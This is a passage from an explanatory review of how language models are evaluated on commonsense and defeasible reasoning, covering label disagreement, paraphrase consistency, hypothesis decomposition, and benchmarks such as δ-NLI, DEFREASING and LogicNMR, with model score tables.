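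When Palta and colleagues showed people all the options together, the majority chose the gold answer for over 87% of the questions, so the 22.4% is not an estimate of how many gold answers are wrong. Even on the questions where the ratings favoured another option, people chose the gold answer about 71% of the time, compared with about 93% on the rest. The researchers read the questions where the ratings and the gold answer disagreed, and found that many were ambiguous or had options that didn't fit. They found few such faults in an equal number of the other questions.

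These questions affected models more than people. GPT-4 chose the gold answer on 54% of the suspect Social IQa questions and 90% of the others. So a model's score on the full test depends partly on how it handles questions that have no clear answer.

Plausibility ratings can also change after people read an argument. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people read arguments written by language models for an answer option. The arguments raised their ratings of implausible wrong answers but lowered their ratings of gold answers that had seemed highly plausible.

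### Mistakes or differences of opinion?

For the headphones pair, the first five labels gave the wrong impression of what people think, and asking more people corrected it, which supports the case for cleaning up the labels. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* treats variation between labellers as noise that can distort estimates of how well systems perform. It adds that most common-sense benchmarks don't come with independent labels from several people, so nobody else can measure the noise.

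More labels did not settle the parachute pair, however. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) argues that a test of whether a machine is human-like should use people's actual responses as the standard, including their uncertainty and errors. When people relabeled Social IQa for the paper, agreement with the published labels was only 68%. The definition of textual entailment also gives some support to using people's responses as the standard, because it refers to what people would typically infer.

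But a large minority can still be wrong. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) studied sentences that leave an action unstated, such as "She began the book", and found that people disagreed because some had trouble imagining a different scenario. For instance, a person might conclude that she was reading the book without considering that she might be writing it. The researchers argue that typically only one label was correct, so preserving the disagreement would preserve a mistake. Such a mistake is especially serious in a test of defeasible inference, which depends on noticing what could defeat a conclusion.

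Asking annotators to explain their labels may help distinguish mistakes from reasonable differences, which counting votes can't do. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had annotators relabel 500 MultiNLI items and explain each label. The annotators then judged whether each explanation was valid, making 7,732 judgements of 1,933 explanations. A label counts as correct if it has a valid explanation and as an error if it doesn't, so an item can have two correct labels. GPT-4 was the best automatic system at finding the errors, though it did worse than people.

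*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a statistical alternative that separates disagreement due to the item, the annotator, the occasion, and the match between annotator and item. This can help researchers decide when a single label is appropriate, but it can't settle whose opinion should count. Benchmark makers can also publish individual judgments alongside a single label. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which tests whether models can identify a word's meaning in context, provides one corrected label per item along with every reviewer's choice and reasons.

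### How common is common sense?

In *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, Whiting and Watts (2024) measured how widely people share common-sense beliefs. They collected 4,407 claims from sources including news reports, campaign emails, books of aphorisms and the ATOMIC collection. Each of 2,046 people saw 50 of the claims and said whether they agreed with each and whether they thought most other people would.

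A claim scores highly if people agree about it and also know that they agree. If s is the share of people who accept the claim:

consensus = 2 × |s − 0.5|

awareness = share of people who correctly predict the majority's answer

commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) applies the formula to the claim that experience is imperative to run a country. Of the people asked, 86% agreed and 95% thought that most others would. This gives a consensus of 73%, an awareness of 95% and a commonsensicality of 83%. A claim that split people 55 to 45, like the hypothesis about the running man, would have a consensus of 10%.

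Plain factual claims about the physical world scored highest. Whiting told Penn Today, a university news service, that age, education and political leaning made little difference to how commonsensical a person was, but that people better at understanding others' thoughts scored higher.

Whiting and Watts also asked how many beliefs a whole group shares. In their measure, pq common sense, a fraction p of the people all give the same responses to a fraction q of the claims. If two people out of three give matching responses to the same two claims out of three, p and q are both two-thirds. Nobody had rated every claim, so the researchers trained a model to predict the missing responses, as CSSLab's *Commonsensicality* explains.

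In *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, a set of slides about the study, Liu (2024) reports the result for a sample of 50 claims. Only about 8% of people shared the same beliefs about a quarter of the claims, and almost nobody agreed on half of them. Whiting and Watts think even these figures are probably too high, because their model tended to overestimate agreement.

These numbers for pq common sense can be low even when a clear majority agrees on every claim, because the same people have to match on all the claims in the set. If 80% of people gave the usual answer to each of 12 unrelated claims, only about 7% would give it to all 12. Also, more than a third of the 4,407 claims were aphorisms or came from news reports and campaign emails, which people are likely to disagree about. A benchmark about everyday events, such as a glass falling, should produce much more agreement than this collection.

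### Comparing people with models

Nguyen and colleagues asked 35 language models the same questions, including GPT-5, though most date from 2024 or earlier. They scored each model on how often it agreed with the human majority and how often it correctly predicted that majority, then combined the two scores as before. They compared each model with a person using only the 50 claims that person had rated.

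Of the 35 models, 25 scored below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of people, while Claude 3 Opus scored higher than only about a third. Some small open models scored as high as GPT-4 and GPT-5 or higher. People had an advantage because their own answers helped determine the majority, but the researchers report similar results from an alternative calculation.

This score still depends on majority votes, even when the majority is small. For example, 12 of 21 people agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up". Claude 3 Opus disagreed but correctly predicted that most people would agree. It lost credit for giving the same answer as the other nine people, though its prediction suggests it had the relevant knowledge of popular opinion.

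The second comparison avoids this problem by treating a model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that would say yes. Nguyen and colleagues calculated each claim's commonsensicality in that population and compared it with the human result. The highest correlation for any model was 0.43, compared with 0.60 between two random halves of the human sample. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.13. Many models assigned almost all the probability to one answer, even on claims that divided people. The researchers think this is probably due to the training that makes models follow instructions and give answers people prefer.

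## Are a model's answers consistent across rewordings and parts of one problem?

A δ-NLI worker who wanted to suggest that a customer is smiling could write "The man got a discount" or "The man saved 10% with a coupon". The choice shouldn't matter to a model that can make the inference. But the benchmark contains only the version the worker chose, so a model that answers wrong may have misread the sentence, or it may have understood the sentence and drawn the wrong conclusion. Srikanth and colleagues compare this to a child who gets a word problem about 7 + 7 wrong. The teacher can't tell whether the child can't add or didn't follow the story. A right answer is ambiguous too, since the model might have failed on the other wording.

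### Paraphrases that keep the label

To distinguish between the two possibilities, Srikanth and colleagues took 250 problems from ART, the test of explanations for short stories, and 250 from each part of δ-NLI. Online workers reworded the updates in δ-NLI and the two explanations in ART, leaving the rest of each problem unchanged.

The researchers asked for "label-preserving paraphrases". Each new sentence could differ slightly in meaning from the original, but it had to keep the correct label, fit the same situation and not contradict the rest of the problem. For example, one norm in δ-SOCIAL is that it's okay to cancel a job interview, and the update is that you are too lazy to get out of bed. The researchers accepted a paraphrase about lacking the motivation to leave the comfort of your bed, but rejected one about feeling too sick to get up, because illness is a good reason to cancel.

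The ParaNLU dataset has 7,782 human paraphrases of 1,000 problems. For each problem, three workers each wrote three paraphrases, while an on-screen meter showed how much their wording overlapped with the original. One of the researchers then checked every paraphrase. Three other people checked a sample of 100, and agreement among the four was high (a Fleiss's κ of 0.81, where 1 is perfect).

### Measuring consistency

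Let θ be the share of one problem's paraphrases that a model gets right. If we pick two of them at random, the model gets both right with probability θ² and both wrong with probability (1 − θ)². Paraphrastic consistency, P_C, is the average of the sum over all problems, which the formula writes as E:

P_C = E[θ² + (1 − θ)²]

Here are three models that all have an overall accuracy of 80%:

| Pattern of answers | P_C | Share of variance due to wording |
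|---|---|---|
| All paraphrases right on 80% of problems, all wrong on the rest | 1.00 | 0% |
| All right on half of the problems, 60% right on the other half | 0.76 | 75% |
| 80% of the paraphrases right on every problem | 0.68 | 100% |

In the last row, P_C is 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. The first model fails only on problems it can't solve in any wording. The third can solve every problem in some wordings, so all its errors depend on the phrasing.

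The last column comes from rearranging the formula. Multiplying out the brackets gives

P_C = 1 − 2 × E[θ(1 − θ)]

and θ(1 − θ) is the variance of a right-or-wrong score within one problem. If A is the overall accuracy, the total variance of the scores is A(1 − A), which splits into two parts:

A(1 − A) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ)

The first part comes from wording, and the second from some problems being harder for the model than others. The share due to wording is the first part divided by the total, which equals (1 − P_C) / [2A(1 − A)].

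P_C is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the model's accuracy. Its minimum is 0.68 at 80% accuracy and 0.905 at 95%, so a P_C of 0.91 is good for a model with 80% accuracy but nearly the worst possible for one with 95%. A program that gives every problem the same label has a perfect P_C of 1, because rewording never changes its answer.

### Results on ParaNLU

Srikanth and colleagues had deliberately chosen problems on which RoBERTa's confidence in the right answer ranged evenly from 0 to 1, so ParaNLU has many more hard problems than an ordinary test set. They reweighted the results to correct for this. Each cell gives accuracy on the paraphrases, then P_C, both as percentages:

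| Model | ART | δ-SNLI | δ-ATOMIC | δ-SOCIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 52.4 / 100 | 52.6 / 80.9 | 53.2 / 76.5 | 54.9 / 78.5 |
| BiLSTM (not pretrained) | 51.6 / 100 | 60.4 / 74.2 | 61.1 / 74.8 | 59.7 / 72.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 81.5 / 86.3 | 84.6 / 90.1 | 77.9 / 87.1 | 87.8 / 91.9 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 77.3 / 79.7 | 80.5 / 84.1 | 81.8 / 87.3 | 78.6 / 83.7 |
| GPT-3 Curie (prompted) | 51.4 / 79.1 | 51.3 / 88.0 | 50.6 / 89.6 | 53.0 / 90.9 |

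By the formula above, wording accounts for 37% to 45% of the variance in RoBERTa's scores, depending on the data source. Most of its errors therefore come from problems that are hard for it in any wording, but a large minority depend on the wording. GPT-3 Curie was about as consistent as RoBERTa on δ-NLI, but it was barely more accurate than chance, so it may have favoured one label.

DeBERTa scored higher than RoBERTa on all four ordinary test sets, but it was less accurate and less consistent on the paraphrases for every dataset except δ-ATOMIC. This suggests that a ranking based on one wording per problem may change when the problems are reworded, though the comparison isn't quite fair because the researchers used RoBERTa's confidence to choose the problems.

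Some of this variation may also be due to missing knowledge rather than language. A reader has to know what coupons do to see that "saved 10% with a coupon" means the man got a discount. A stricter definition of paraphrase would probably produce higher consistency.

A comparison with machine-written paraphrases supports this suspicion. Srikanth and colleagues used two programs, one a version of GPT-3, to reword the same sentences without being given the rest of the problem, and again kept only valid paraphrases. RoBERTa was more consistent on these than on the human paraphrases in every source except δ-SOCIAL. The human paraphrases differed more from the originals in vocabulary, grammar and meaning. A test that uses only automatic paraphrases will therefore tend to overstate how well models handle the range of ways people write.

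Annotation artefacts could also explain inconsistency, because rewording a sentence may remove the cue that a model relied on. The researchers split the δ-NLI problems by whether a model could label them from the original update alone. On δ-SNLI, RoBERTa's P_C was 91.4% for those that could be labelled this way, which probably contain most of the cues, and 84.0% for the rest. In the other parts of δ-NLI, the two groups were within three points of each other. RoBERTa was also inconsistent on items without an obvious cue, so artefacts can't be the whole explanation.

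Consistency (P_C) and accuracy both rose with more pretraining across RoBERTa-style models trained on between 1 million and about 30 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of general text. The share of variance due to wording fell quickly up to 100 million tokens and then changed little. Fine-tuning, however, lowered P_C. After training on 5% or less of the δ-NLI examples, RoBERTa was almost perfectly consistent, but only because it gave every problem the same label. As it saw more examples and learned to tell strengtheners from weakeners, it became less consistent but more accurate, so the drop in consistency is little reason to avoid fine-tuning.

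### Rewording with newer models

Recent models still change their answers when the wording changes, at least on other kinds of question. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on reworded questions about facts and mathematics. The models often got a question right in its original form and wrong in another. They also often got at least one wording right, which the researchers take as a sign that the models have the knowledge but don't retrieve it reliably. This interpretation is more convincing for open-ended questions than for multiple choice, where a model guessing among four options would get at least one of five wordings right 76% of the time.

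*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that only a minority of models nearly always chose the same answer across all paraphrases of a question. *RoParQ* (2025) found that larger models were typically more robust, but gaps remained.

A chatbot's answer can also vary when the wording stays the same. Jhang asked models how probable δ-SNLI hypotheses were and sent some prompts twice. The two estimates differed by an average of 9.6 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and 2.3 points for gpt-6.1-sol. A paraphrase test of such models should also repeat the original wording, or researchers will attribute some of this random variation to the rewording.

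Jhang also introduced the update with "Someone said that" instead of "Here is something else you learned". In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and settings, the estimates then moved less in the labelled direction, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. This is reasonable, because hearsay is weaker evidence. But some models' estimates also moved in the wrong direction more often. For claude-sonnet-5.5, this happened after 7.9% of the updates stated as fact and 12.5% of those presented as hearsay. An anonymous report that two men are holding pitchforks is weak evidence that they are farmers, but it is hard to see why it would make that less likely.

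### Splitting a hypothesis into parts

Even when the wording stays the same, a model's verdict on a whole sentence can conflict with its verdicts on the parts. In *NLI under the Microscope*, Srikanth and Rudinger had Llama 3 8B split hypotheses into short claims, called atoms, each of which follows from the hypothesis. For example, the atoms of "Two men cut grass by hand" include the claims that there are two people, that they are men, that they are cutting grass and that they are doing it by hand.

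In ordinary natural language inference, the verdicts have to fit together in these ways:

- If the premise entails the hypothesis, it must entail every atom.
- If it contradicts the hypothesis, it must contradict at least one atom.
- If the hypothesis is neutral, at least one atom must be neutral and the premise must not contradict any.

The second rule isn't strictly valid. The premise that only one of two chairs is occupied contradicts the claim that both are, but either chair could be the occupied one. Photo captions rarely have this form, so the rule is probably good enough for SNLI.

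Srikanth and Rudinger tested six models on 1,000 SNLI items. GPT-4o's answers for an item and its atoms were consistent on 87.9% of items, and GPT-3.5's on 74.4%. GPT-4o mini had the highest accuracy, at 89.8%, but was consistent on only 84.0%. Models were much less consistent when their answer for the whole item was wrong. Llama 3 8B was consistent on 88.2% of the items it labelled correctly and 41.2% of the others. An inconsistency is therefore a sign that the answer for the whole item may be wrong. Some inconsistencies, however, arise because atoms can be oddly phrased ("The thing the person is eating is a sandwich").

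### Atoms in defeasible inference

No such rules work for δ-NLI, because an update can affect the parts of a hypothesis differently. In one item, a man with a mallet and chisel stands beside an abstract sculpture, and the hypothesis is that he is trying to finish his sculpture for a church. The update is that he has taken his first strike against the granite:

| Atom | Effect of the update |
|---|---|
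| He is trying to finish something. | weakens it |
| What he is trying to finish is a sculpture. | strengthens it |
| The sculpture is for a church. | none |

The update weakens the hypothesis as a whole. The hypothesis is true only if all its atoms are true, so a fall in the probability of one can outweigh a rise in another. In other items with mixed effects, the rise outweighs the fall.

One of the researchers labelled 4,079 atom-update pairs, covering nearly all of the δ-SNLI test set. The researchers call an atom critical if the update affects it most strongly in the direction of the item's label. For the hypothesis that a man in an orange vest stands on a dock, an update about purple yarn makes the colour of the vest critical, and an update saying he is on his boat makes the dock critical.

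The models received ten solved examples and had to say whether the update made the hypothesis, or a single atom, more or less likely. For atoms, they could also answer that the update made no difference. An explanation of the last column follows the table.

| Model | Whole items | All atoms | Critical atoms | Whole item right when a critical atom was wrong | Inferential consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
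| GPT-4o | 92.6% | 77.2% | 83.5% | 75.5% | 88.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.0% | 73.8% | 81.9% | 64.5% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 86.9% | 74.8% | 79.4% | 66.4% | 81.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 82.3% | 68.5% | 72.1% | 60.5% | 76.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.5% | 66.1% | 76.4% | 49.7% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.1% | 65.3% | 77.0% | 45.9% | 74.5% |

Every model did worse on the atoms than on whole items. When GPT-4o misjudged the part of the hypothesis that mattered most, it still chose the right label for the whole item three times out of four. Srikanth and Rudinger say this casts doubt on how robust such reasoning is. It may also reflect the fact that only the atoms allow the answer "none". A model that thinks an update has only a slight effect may answer "none" for the atom and be marked wrong, then choose the right direction for the whole item. The atoms' labels also come mainly from one person, though a second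 person's labels for a sample of 100 agreed well with them.

Inferential consistency uses the same formula as P_C, but θ is a model's accuracy on the items that share a critical atom. For example, two items share the critical atom that the people are tall. In one, they step over several logs at once, and in the other, they can easily touch the top of a train. Every model drew the inference about the train, but several missed the one about the logs.

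The scores rise with accuracy, and accuracy seems to explain nearly all of the rise. There are about five items per critical atom, and the formula counts each item as agreeing with itself. If errors were scattered at random over groups of five, a model would score 89.0% at GPT-4o's accuracy and 74.5% at Llama 3 8B's, almost exactly what the two models scored. The calculation is rough because the groups vary in size, but it gives little reason to think that a model that gets one item about tall people right is especially likely to get the next one right. On the paraphrases in δ-SNLI, however, RoBERTa's errors do cluster by problem, since its actual P_C is 90.1% and the same calculation gives only about 77%.

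### How many different inferences does the test contain?

The decomposition also shows how much of a benchmark's content repeats. After merging atoms with the same meaning, Srikanth and Rudinger found 349 different critical atoms in the 1,761 δ-SNLI test items they could analyse. One of the most common, that some people are friends of the person in the scene, is critical in 21 items, and "The person is a man" is critical in 20. When they replaced each atom with the question it answers, such as what the people are doing, only 223 different questions remained. This repetition lets researchers test one conclusion against different evidence, but it also means that a high score covers a narrower range of everyday knowledge than the number of items suggests.

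Splitting the hypotheses also exposed some faulty items. In 70 of the 1,761 items, no atom's likelihood changed in the direction of the item's label. Of these, 28 were missing an atom, but most of the others were flawed. One hypothesis is that a woman has an important meeting in the building, and the supposed weakener is that she is wearing a janitor's uniform. The researchers marked every atom as unaffected because they did not want to endorse the stereotype. A model that agreed with them would have no correct answer, since δ-NLI requires it to choose between strengthening and weakening.

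### Scores on δ-NLI since 2024

GPT-4o's 92.6%, from a version released in August 2024, is for δ-SNLI only. *ArgGYM*, from September 2026, has results for newer open-weight models on 900 items, 300 from each part of δ-NLI:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 88.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.6% |
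| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 87.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, without written reasoning | 86.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 81.7% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 81.6% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 76.2% |

With 900 items, the top few scores are too close to rank those models. Eight of the twelve scores are above 83.1%, the average of the three human figures from 2020, though the human raters could also answer "neutral".

Jhang's October 2026 experiment is the nearest equivalent for newer closed models. In it, gpt-6.1-sol moved its estimate in the labelled direction after 82.5% of updates, and both claude-sonnet-5.5 and gemini-3.8-flash with high reasoning effort did so after 84.6%. These figures aren't comparable with accuracy, because a model could leave its estimate unchanged, as gpt-6.1-sol did about 8% of the time.

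*ArgGYM* also reports that Qwen3.5-4B scored 82.4% on the full δ-NLI test set, rising to 84.4% after training on formal argument problems with explicit rules. Part of the gain came from fewer unreadable answers. On items where both versions gave a readable answer, accuracy rose by only about one point, from 84.5% to 85.6%, while the trained model's success on the formal problems more than doubled.

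## Can defeasible reasoning be tested apart from knowledge of the world?

Someone who hears that Tweety is a penguin and still expects Tweety to fly may be reasoning badly, or may not know that penguins can't fly. δ-NLI cannot separate these faults. Allaway and McKeown (2025), in *Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING*, give the example of Rob, who is late for work because he missed the bus. Learning that Rob rides a bike to work makes that explanation less likely. Learning that he rides a tricycle weakens it much less, because adults don't ride tricycles and children don't go to work. A model that had never learned who rides tricycles would miss this difference, however well it reasoned.

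Researchers have tried two remedies, often together. They state the rule in the problem, so that the model doesn't have to recall it from training, and they apply the rule to an invented creature, which leaves the model no other facts about the creature to use.

### Writing out the rules

*LogicNMR* (Xiu, Xiao and Liu, 2022) is a test built from explicit default rules that nobody could guess from experience, such as "If someone is dynamic then he is cute, unless he is petite". If we are told that Amery is dynamic, the correct label for "Amery is cute" is "true". If we then learn that he is petite, and no other rule applies, the label becomes "unknown".

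Each problem has up to 12 such rules about one person, followed by five new facts, with a question after each fact. A logic program works out the answers, so the labels don't depend on anyone's judgement. To keep the problems simple, Xiu and colleagues allowed only sets of rules with a single extension, which excludes cases like the Republican Quaker.

Fine-tuned models scored at least 94.4% when the training and test problems had the same number of new facts. But a RoBERTa model trained on problems with one new fact scored 99.6% on other such problems, 60.1% on those with two and 50.0% on those with three. It had evidently learned something narrower than how to apply the rules. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from 2026, did much better, scoring 94.1% on the full test without any fine-tuning on LogicNMR, according to *ArgGYM*.

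LogicNMR removes the need for common sense by listing the exceptions to a rule after the word "unless". A model only has to check whether a listed exception applies. Everyday rules have no such list, so applying them can also require deciding whether something new is an exception, which LogicNMR does not test.

### Generics as rules

A generic, such as "birds fly", is a generalisation without a quantifier such as "all" or "most". It can be true despite exceptions, and it doesn't specify what they are. Counting cases doesn't settle whether a generic is true. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, point out that "Canadians are right-handed" is false although most Canadians are, while "ducks lay eggs" is true although only some ducks do.

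People can therefore learn of an exception and go on believing the generic. *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (2024) found a similar pattern in seven language models given exceptions such as "Penguins don't fly". Allaway and McKeown were interested instead in how exceptions change a conclusion drawn from the generic.

### Do Wumoxes sleep in trees?

One of the generics in their dataset, DEFREASING, is "Cats sleep in trees". The model also reads that a Wumox is a cat, and the conclusion is that Wumoxes sleep in trees. Since there is no such animal, the model can't have read about its habits. It then receives one of five kinds of evidence and has to say whether the conclusion is now more likely, less likely or unaffected:

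| Kind of evidence | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Another cat that fits the rule | Leopards are cats. Leopards sleep in trees. | strengthens |
| A different animal with the same habit | Koalas are not cats. Koalas sleep in trees. | strengthens |
| A cat that breaks the rule | Cheetahs are cats. Cheetahs do not sleep in trees. | weakens |
| A different animal without the habit | Dogs are not cats. Dogs do not sleep in trees. | no impact |
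| Another habit of cats | Cats sleep in beds. | no impact |

The koala label is the least obvious. It relies on a 1990 study by the psychologist Daniel Osherson and colleagues, who found that people consider an argument stronger when its evidence is more diverse.

The leopard and cheetah items also have a two-step version, in which the Wumox is a kind of leopard or a kind of cheetah. If Wumoxes are cheetahs and cheetahs don't sleep in trees, a reasoner should give up the conclusion altogether, because information about a narrower group overrides information about a wider one. In the one-step version, the cheetahs only show that the rule has exceptions, and the Wumox may not be an exception.

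Finally, every kind of evidence except the last comes in two forms, one with real leopards, koalas, cheetahs or dogs and one with an invented animal in their place, which makes 13 versions of each problem. A model that relies on what it knows about leopards should answer the two forms differently.

Allaway and McKeown generated all 94,671 items automatically from 8,726 generics about animals, using an existing collection that lists cases and exceptions for each. They could find suitable unrelated animals for only 200 of the generics, so only about 9% of the labels are "no impact", while about 54% are "strengthens" and 37% are "weakens".

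### How 12 models did

With labels this uneven, a model can have high accuracy without ever answering "no impact". Allaway and McKeown therefore also report macro-F1, which gives the three labels equal weight. For each label, F1 combines precision (the share of the model's uses of the label that are right) with recall (the share of the items with that label that the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

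Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. A model that never answers "no impact" has an F1 of zero for that label, so its macro-F1 can't exceed two-thirds. Llama 3 8B had the highest macro-F1 of the 12 models, 0.64, although its accuracy was 89%.

These are the accuracies of seven of the models on the one-step items, averaged over three prompts. To save money, the researchers tested the OpenAI models only on the 200 generics for which they had found an unrelated animal:

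| Model | Leopards | Koalas | Cheetahs | Dogs | Beds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.9% | 93.6% | 94.2% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Starling 7B | 99.9% | 49.0% | 66.6% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 95.2% | 25.8% | 50.9% | 66.4% | 50.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 71.7% | 11.3% | 86.6% | 48.8% | 49.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.1% | 63.0% | 83.4% | 19.9% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 100% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.8% | 0.0% | 98.6% | 100% | 94.3% |

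Eight of the 12 models did better on confirming cases like the leopards than on exceptions like the cheetahs. Four models, including Llama 3 and Starling, were right less than 7% of the time on both kinds of irrelevant evidence. GPT-4 and GPT-4o recognised irrelevant evidence almost perfectly, but they also wrongly answered "no impact" to nearly every confirming case.

Every model did worse on the koala items than on the leopard items. One reason may be the word "not" in "Koalas are not cats". Most of the models wrongly answered "weakens" more often when the evidence contained "not". The correlation was as high as 0.77 for Starling with one prompt, though it was close to zero for GPT-4. But the items with "not" are also the ones about animals outside the group, so we can't tell from the correlation whether the word or the change of animal caused the errors.

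The wording of the prompt had large effects that the averages don't show. Llama 3.1 8B was right on about 95% of the one-step confirming cases with real animals when asked whether the conclusion was more or less likely, but on 0.1% when asked whether the evidence strengthened or weakened the conclusion. A model that couldn't recognize supporting evidence would have failed with both wordings.

### Do people agree with the labels?

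Allaway and McKeown had two language researchers familiar with generics answer the questions for 30 of the generics. Their answers matched the labels 79% of the time on average, and they agreed with each other on 82% of the questions that both answered. Most of the problems were with the koala and cheetah items. With real animals, the two agreed on only 50% of the koala items and 40% of the cheetah items. These agreement rates are rough because both annotators were given only 10 of the same generics.

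Some of the real animals were poor choices. For the generic "hawks eat rabbits", the different animal was the weasel, but it is hard to see why what weasels eat should make anyone more confident about what a kind of hawk eats. For "moose have teeth", the exception was "moose that have lost their teeth", which is a valid exception but gives no evidence about other moose.

With invented animals, the annotators agreed completely. They accepted every "weakens" label and rejected every "strengthens" label on the koala items, answering "no impact" instead. A reader who knows koalas and leopards can judge whether they are alike in ways that matter for sleeping in trees. A reader told only that Yebs are not cats and sleep in trees has no basis for connecting them with Wumoxes. Using an invented name removed knowledge needed for the inference, so it changed the right answer as well as controlling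 for what the reader knew.

When Allaway and McKeown changed those labels to "no impact", Llama 3's macro-F1 fell from 0.64 to 0.60 and Zephyr's rose from 0.59 to 0.70, which made Zephyr the highest-scoring model. The change affected fewer than 9% of the items. No model did well on either version, but which one scored highest depended on a label that both annotators had rejected.

The models usually scored about the same with real and invented animals. The largest average gap was on the one-step exceptions, where they did 8 points worse with real animals. GPT-4 was right on about 60% of these items with real animals and 95% with invented ones. The annotators disagreed about the real exceptions but agreed about the invented ones, so some of GPT-4's apparent errors may be reasonable answers to items like the toothless moose.

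### Is "no impact" a wrong answer?

GPT-4o's answers to the leopard items are also easier to defend than its score of 0.8% suggests. The text already states that cats sleep in trees and that a Wumox is a cat. In default logic, a reasoner can conclude from this that Wumoxes sleep in trees, and since acceptance has no degrees, the information about leopards can't strengthen that conclusion.

In terms of probability, leopards should help a little. Suppose a reader who accepts the rule thinks it equally likely that 95% or 70% of the kinds of cat sleep in trees, and treats Wumoxes and the animal in the evidence as random kinds of cat. (These numbers are invented.) The probability that Wumoxes sleep in trees then changes as follows:

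| What the reader knows | Probability that Wumoxes sleep in trees |
|---|---|
| The rule only | 82.5% |
| The rule, and that leopards sleep in trees | 84.4% |
| The rule, and that cheetahs do not | 73.6% |

The leopards add about 2 points and the cheetahs subtract about 9. Someone who already expects the rule to hold learns more from an exception than from another case that fits. A model that ignored small changes would therefore get the cheetahs right and the leopards wrong, as GPT-4o did. If the animal is real, a reader may also already know its habits and so learn nothing from the evidence.

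Two arguments count against GPT-4o's answers. First, the question offered "more likely" as an option without requiring a large change, and the annotators chose it for at least 80% of the confirming cases in every version. Second, the answers are harder to defend in the two-step version. If a Wumox is a leopard, learning that leopards sleep in trees rules out the possibility that leopards are an exception, as cheetahs are. That should make a real difference, but GPT-4o was right on only 11% of these items and GPT-4 on 13%.

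GPT-4o's overall accuracy was about 55%, averaged over the three prompts. (The paper's summary of results gives 41%, which doesn't match its detailed figures.) If "no impact" were the correct answer for all the one-step leopard and koala items, its accuracy would be about 85%, assuming that nearly all its wrong answers there were "no impact". Whether most of its errors on DEFREASING are really errors therefore depends on how much a single confirming case should count.

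### Twenty problems for 28 models

Kirkpatrick and Sterken avoided questions of degree by asking only whether a conclusion follows. They tested 28 models on 20 patterns of inference from the literature on non-monotonic logic, including some of Lifschitz's. In one, dogs have tails, David and Chuck are dogs, and Chuck doesn't have a tail. The model has to say whether we can defeasibly infer that David has a tail, and the prescribed answer is yes. In another, adults have driving licences and Mary doesn't have one, and the prescribed answer is that we can infer she isn't an adult.

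Each pattern had 20 examples with familiar kinds and 20 with invented ones, such as "Zarpies live in the ocean". The models' answers to the two sets were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.95, so the facts they had learned about dogs or birds had little influence. The correct answers came from specialists, and Elio and Pelletier had found that ordinary people follow specialists' conventions only some of the time.

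The main scores cover 15 patterns that the researchers considered uncontroversial. This is how some of the models did when they had to answer only "yes" or "no", and how their scores changed when they reasoned step by step first:

| Model | Accuracy | Change with step-by-step reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 96.5% | −7.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.0% | −0.3 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 93.5% | −12.6 |
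| Gemma 2 9B | 92.7% | −11.8 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 89.0% | +5.0 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 78.2% | +17.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 78.1% | −41.5 |

Kirkpatrick and Sterken compare these scores with the 50% expected from guessing, but that baseline is too low. The prescribed answer is "yes" for 12 of the 15 patterns, so a program that always answered "yes" would score about 80%. Only about half of the 28 models clearly beat that. The best models beat it by a wide margin, so a bias toward "yes" can't explain their scores.

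Among the models that scored above 75%, reasoning in writing lowered accuracy by an average of 11 points. Some of the written answers suggest that the models misunderstood the word "defeasibly". Gemini 1.5 Flash was told that hummingbirds drink nectar, that Henry and Frank are hummingbirds, that Frank doesn't drink nectar and that Henry is quick. It correctly inferred that Henry probably drinks nectar, but then misunderstood the question and answered "no" because the inference was defeasible and so might be false. Solved examples in the prompt, which show what the question means, raised the accuracy of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o by 16 points but lowered that of Claude 3 Opus by 7.

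The researchers also asked whether the conclusions followed deductively. From "Cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat", it doesn't follow deductively that Chuck is cute, because he may be an exception. From "All cats are cute", it does. These are the average scores of the 28 models on this simplest pattern:

| Question | Correct answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Can we defeasibly infer it from the generic? | yes | 80.5% |
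| Does it follow deductively from the generic? | no | 25.1% |
| Does it follow deductively from the "all" sentence? | yes | 74.8% |

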